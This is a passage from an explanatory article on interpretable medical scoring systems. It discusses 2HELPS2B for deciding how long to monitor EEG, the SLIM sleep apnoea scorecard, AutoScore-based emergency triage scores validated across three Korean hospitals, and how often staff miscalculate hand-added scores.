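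At the University of North Carolina, the intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist began to discuss each patient's 2HELPS2B total once a day. Whalen, Aseem and colleagues (2022), in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, report that monitoring then became shorter at every level of risk, but the change was statistically significant only for a total of 0. Seizure detection stayed the same in the low- and medium-risk groups and fell markedly in the high-risk group. There were only 30 high-risk patients across both periods, so the fall could be due to chance, or the shorter monitoring could have missed seizures.

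Clio Rubinos, who worked on the programme, later reported in VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025) that monitoring had fallen only for patients with a total of 0 and that the overall rate of detected seizures had not changed significantly. Rubinos added that a neurologist in Mexico City with a single EEG machine now uses the score to decide when to move the machine to the next patient. A 3% risk of missing a seizure is easier to accept there, because another patient would otherwise get no monitoring.

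### Would a black box have saved as many hours?

These before-and-after studies can show that staff used a score, how monitoring changed, and roughly whether detected seizures became rarer, but not that readable points caused the change. In North Carolina, the score was introduced together with a daily conversation between two specialists, which might have shortened monitoring on its own. In Texas, the reports began to include a recommended number of hours, and a black-box model could have produced the same recommendation.

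Having any rule for when to stop monitoring may matter most. According to Rubinos, earlier guidelines recommended 24 to 48 hours of monitoring for everyone, so any reasonably accurate way to identify low-risk patients would have freed up machines.

A hospital group could distinguish between these explanations by giving every ward the same recommendations but showing the points behind them only to some wards, chosen at random. If the wards that saw the points followed the advice more often, or were better at overriding it when it was wrong, that would be evidence for the interpretability explanation. The controlled studies of apartment prices suggest that neither result is certain.

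### Sleep apnoea and emergency triage

The sleep apnoea scorecard from the first section came from a similar collaboration. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted to know whether medical records could identify likely cases without patients' reports of snoring or tiredness. Rudin and Ustun applied SLIM to data from 1,922 patients who had taken an overnight sleep test, and found that models using records alone did about as well as models that also used reported symptoms. SLIM's AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.759 for a black-box support vector machine.

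The doctors also wanted a very short model, points with sensible signs, and false alarms for fewer than 20% of healthy patients. Rudin and Ustun trained 975,000 versions of elastic net, a penalised regression, and only 1% met all three conditions. SLIM always meets such conditions on its training data, but its false-alarm rate in cross-validation was 20.9%, slightly above the limit.

The scorecard detects 61% of cases and correctly clears 79% of people without the condition. STOP-BANG, an older hand-made score, detects 84% and correctly clears 56%. The two percentages add up to almost the same total for both scores, so the new score mainly misses more cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, as the doctors had asked.

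Rudin and Ustun estimate that national use would cost $1.6 billion in extra tests and save $5.9 billion by preventing car accidents in the first year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that patients at one hospital's sleep laboratory are typical of everyone at risk in the United States, and nobody has observed the savings.

Emergency triage provides a harder test of whether scores work at other hospitals. *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool* presents the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), a set of triage scores that estimate the risk of death. SERP was built with AutoScore from more than 300,000 emergency admissions at one large hospital. In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) used AutoScore to build a new version at each of three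 Korean hospitals, then tested every version at all three. The versions predicted death within two days, which occurred in between 0.5% and 0.7% of patients.

| AUC | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score built at A | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| Score built at B | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| Score built at C | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.930 |

The scores ranked patients well everywhere, though their points differ greatly. An unconscious patient gets 13 points in the first version, 33 in the second and 40 in the third. All three use age, consciousness and vital signs, which probably transfer between hospitals better than facts about how a hospital works. However, the AUCs do not show whether a total of 40 means the same risk of death at each hospital.

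Yu and colleagues used old records, so nurses did not use these scores to triage patients. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) described the possible risks of introducing SERP in Singapore, where it originated. At the time, all emergency departments there still used a different national scale.

### How often people get the total wrong

Hospital staff often make mistakes when they calculate hand-made scores. An early warning score, for example, adds points for abnormal vital signs, and staff call for help when the total reaches a threshold. *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* cites a study by Smith and Oakey, who found errors in more than 20% of the totals after a hospital introduced such a score during an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. For many sets of observations, nobody had calculated a total. Other studies it cites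 found high error rates even in a classroom, where nurses only had to enter vital signs from a list, and more errors with more complicated scores.

Small error rates for each item can produce a figure like this. If a nurse assigns the wrong points to 3% of items, 19% of seven-item scores will contain at least one mistake.

Many scoring errors seem to come from choosing the wrong row. *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* reports that nurses' totals were too high for patients with low scores and too low for patients with high scores. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an item that should get zero points can only be scored too high. Blood pressure and heart rate were the most error-prone items, although they look simple. The paper suggests this may be because they have four or five bands each and nurses must decide whether the patient's highest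 or lowest value earns more points. If that is right, the yes-or-no features of 2HELPS2B and MISS should cause fewer mistakes than AutoScore's bands, but nobody has compared them.

People can also add correctly and still reach different scores, because some items require judgment. The HEART score for chest pain gives 0, 1 or 2 points depending on how suspicious the patient's story sounds to the doctor. With 2HELPS2B, two readers may disagree about whether a brief burst on the EEG counts for 2 points, and a single point can change the recommended monitoring from 1 hour to 12. Struck and colleagues cite research showing high agreement on the standard terms for EEG patterns, and advise hospitals to train their readers in those terms.

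Electronic calculation removes addition mistakes and can be faster. *AutoPEWS* describes a hospital where nurses had calculated a children's early warning score by hand for over a decade, and audits often found totals that did not match the recorded vital signs. Automating the calculation improved accuracy without making the score worse at predicting which children would deteriorate. Dean, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy and Timeliness of Nursing Documentation of Pediatric Early Warning Scores*, stress that late totals are also a problem, because a high total may prompt a call to the emergency team.

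However, a computer cannot correct a wrong entry. In one study cited in the paper on paper-based scores, nurses using handheld computers made more errors on the ward than in the classroom.

These findings weaken the claim that small numbers make a score usable by hand, especially when the score is a multiclass table. Scoring the earlier heart disease patient with a MISS table took 12 additions across three columns. If a person gets 1% of additions wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 11%, compared with 4% for the four additions in a single column. Some of these mistakes would change the probabilities but not the predicted class.

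### When a computer does the adding

Users of 2HELPS2B often rely on software for the result, although doctors are supposed to be able to recall the model from its name. The Texas hospitals use a template in the electronic record to add the total and its meaning to EEG reports, and MDCalc has an online calculator, *2HELPS2B Score*.

Small whole numbers still have some uses in that setting. Two doctors can discuss "a total of 1" in a corridor, as the North Carolina team did. Valaparla and colleagues think the score helped EEG specialists communicate with staff who had little EEG training. A hospital can also keep using the score if its computers fail. The software is easy to check because six yes-or-no features allow at most 64 combinations, which a tester can work through by hand.

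Other benefits of scoring systems come from using few features and adding their effects, not from whole-number points. A reader can question a row worth 1.4 points as easily as one worth 1 point. If software always calculates the total, a developer could allow one decimal place and lose less accuracy to rounding. For a multiclass table, the software could also calculate the softmax probabilities and show how much each finding favours the most likely class over the runner-up, which is hard to see from the printed points.

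The value of a short list of features depends on where the data come from. A specialist has to look for each pattern in 2HELPS2B, so adding a seventh feature would take more time for every patient. A triage score calculated directly from vital signs in the electronic record could use 20 features without giving the nurse extra work. The only reason to keep it short would be to make it easier to understand and check.
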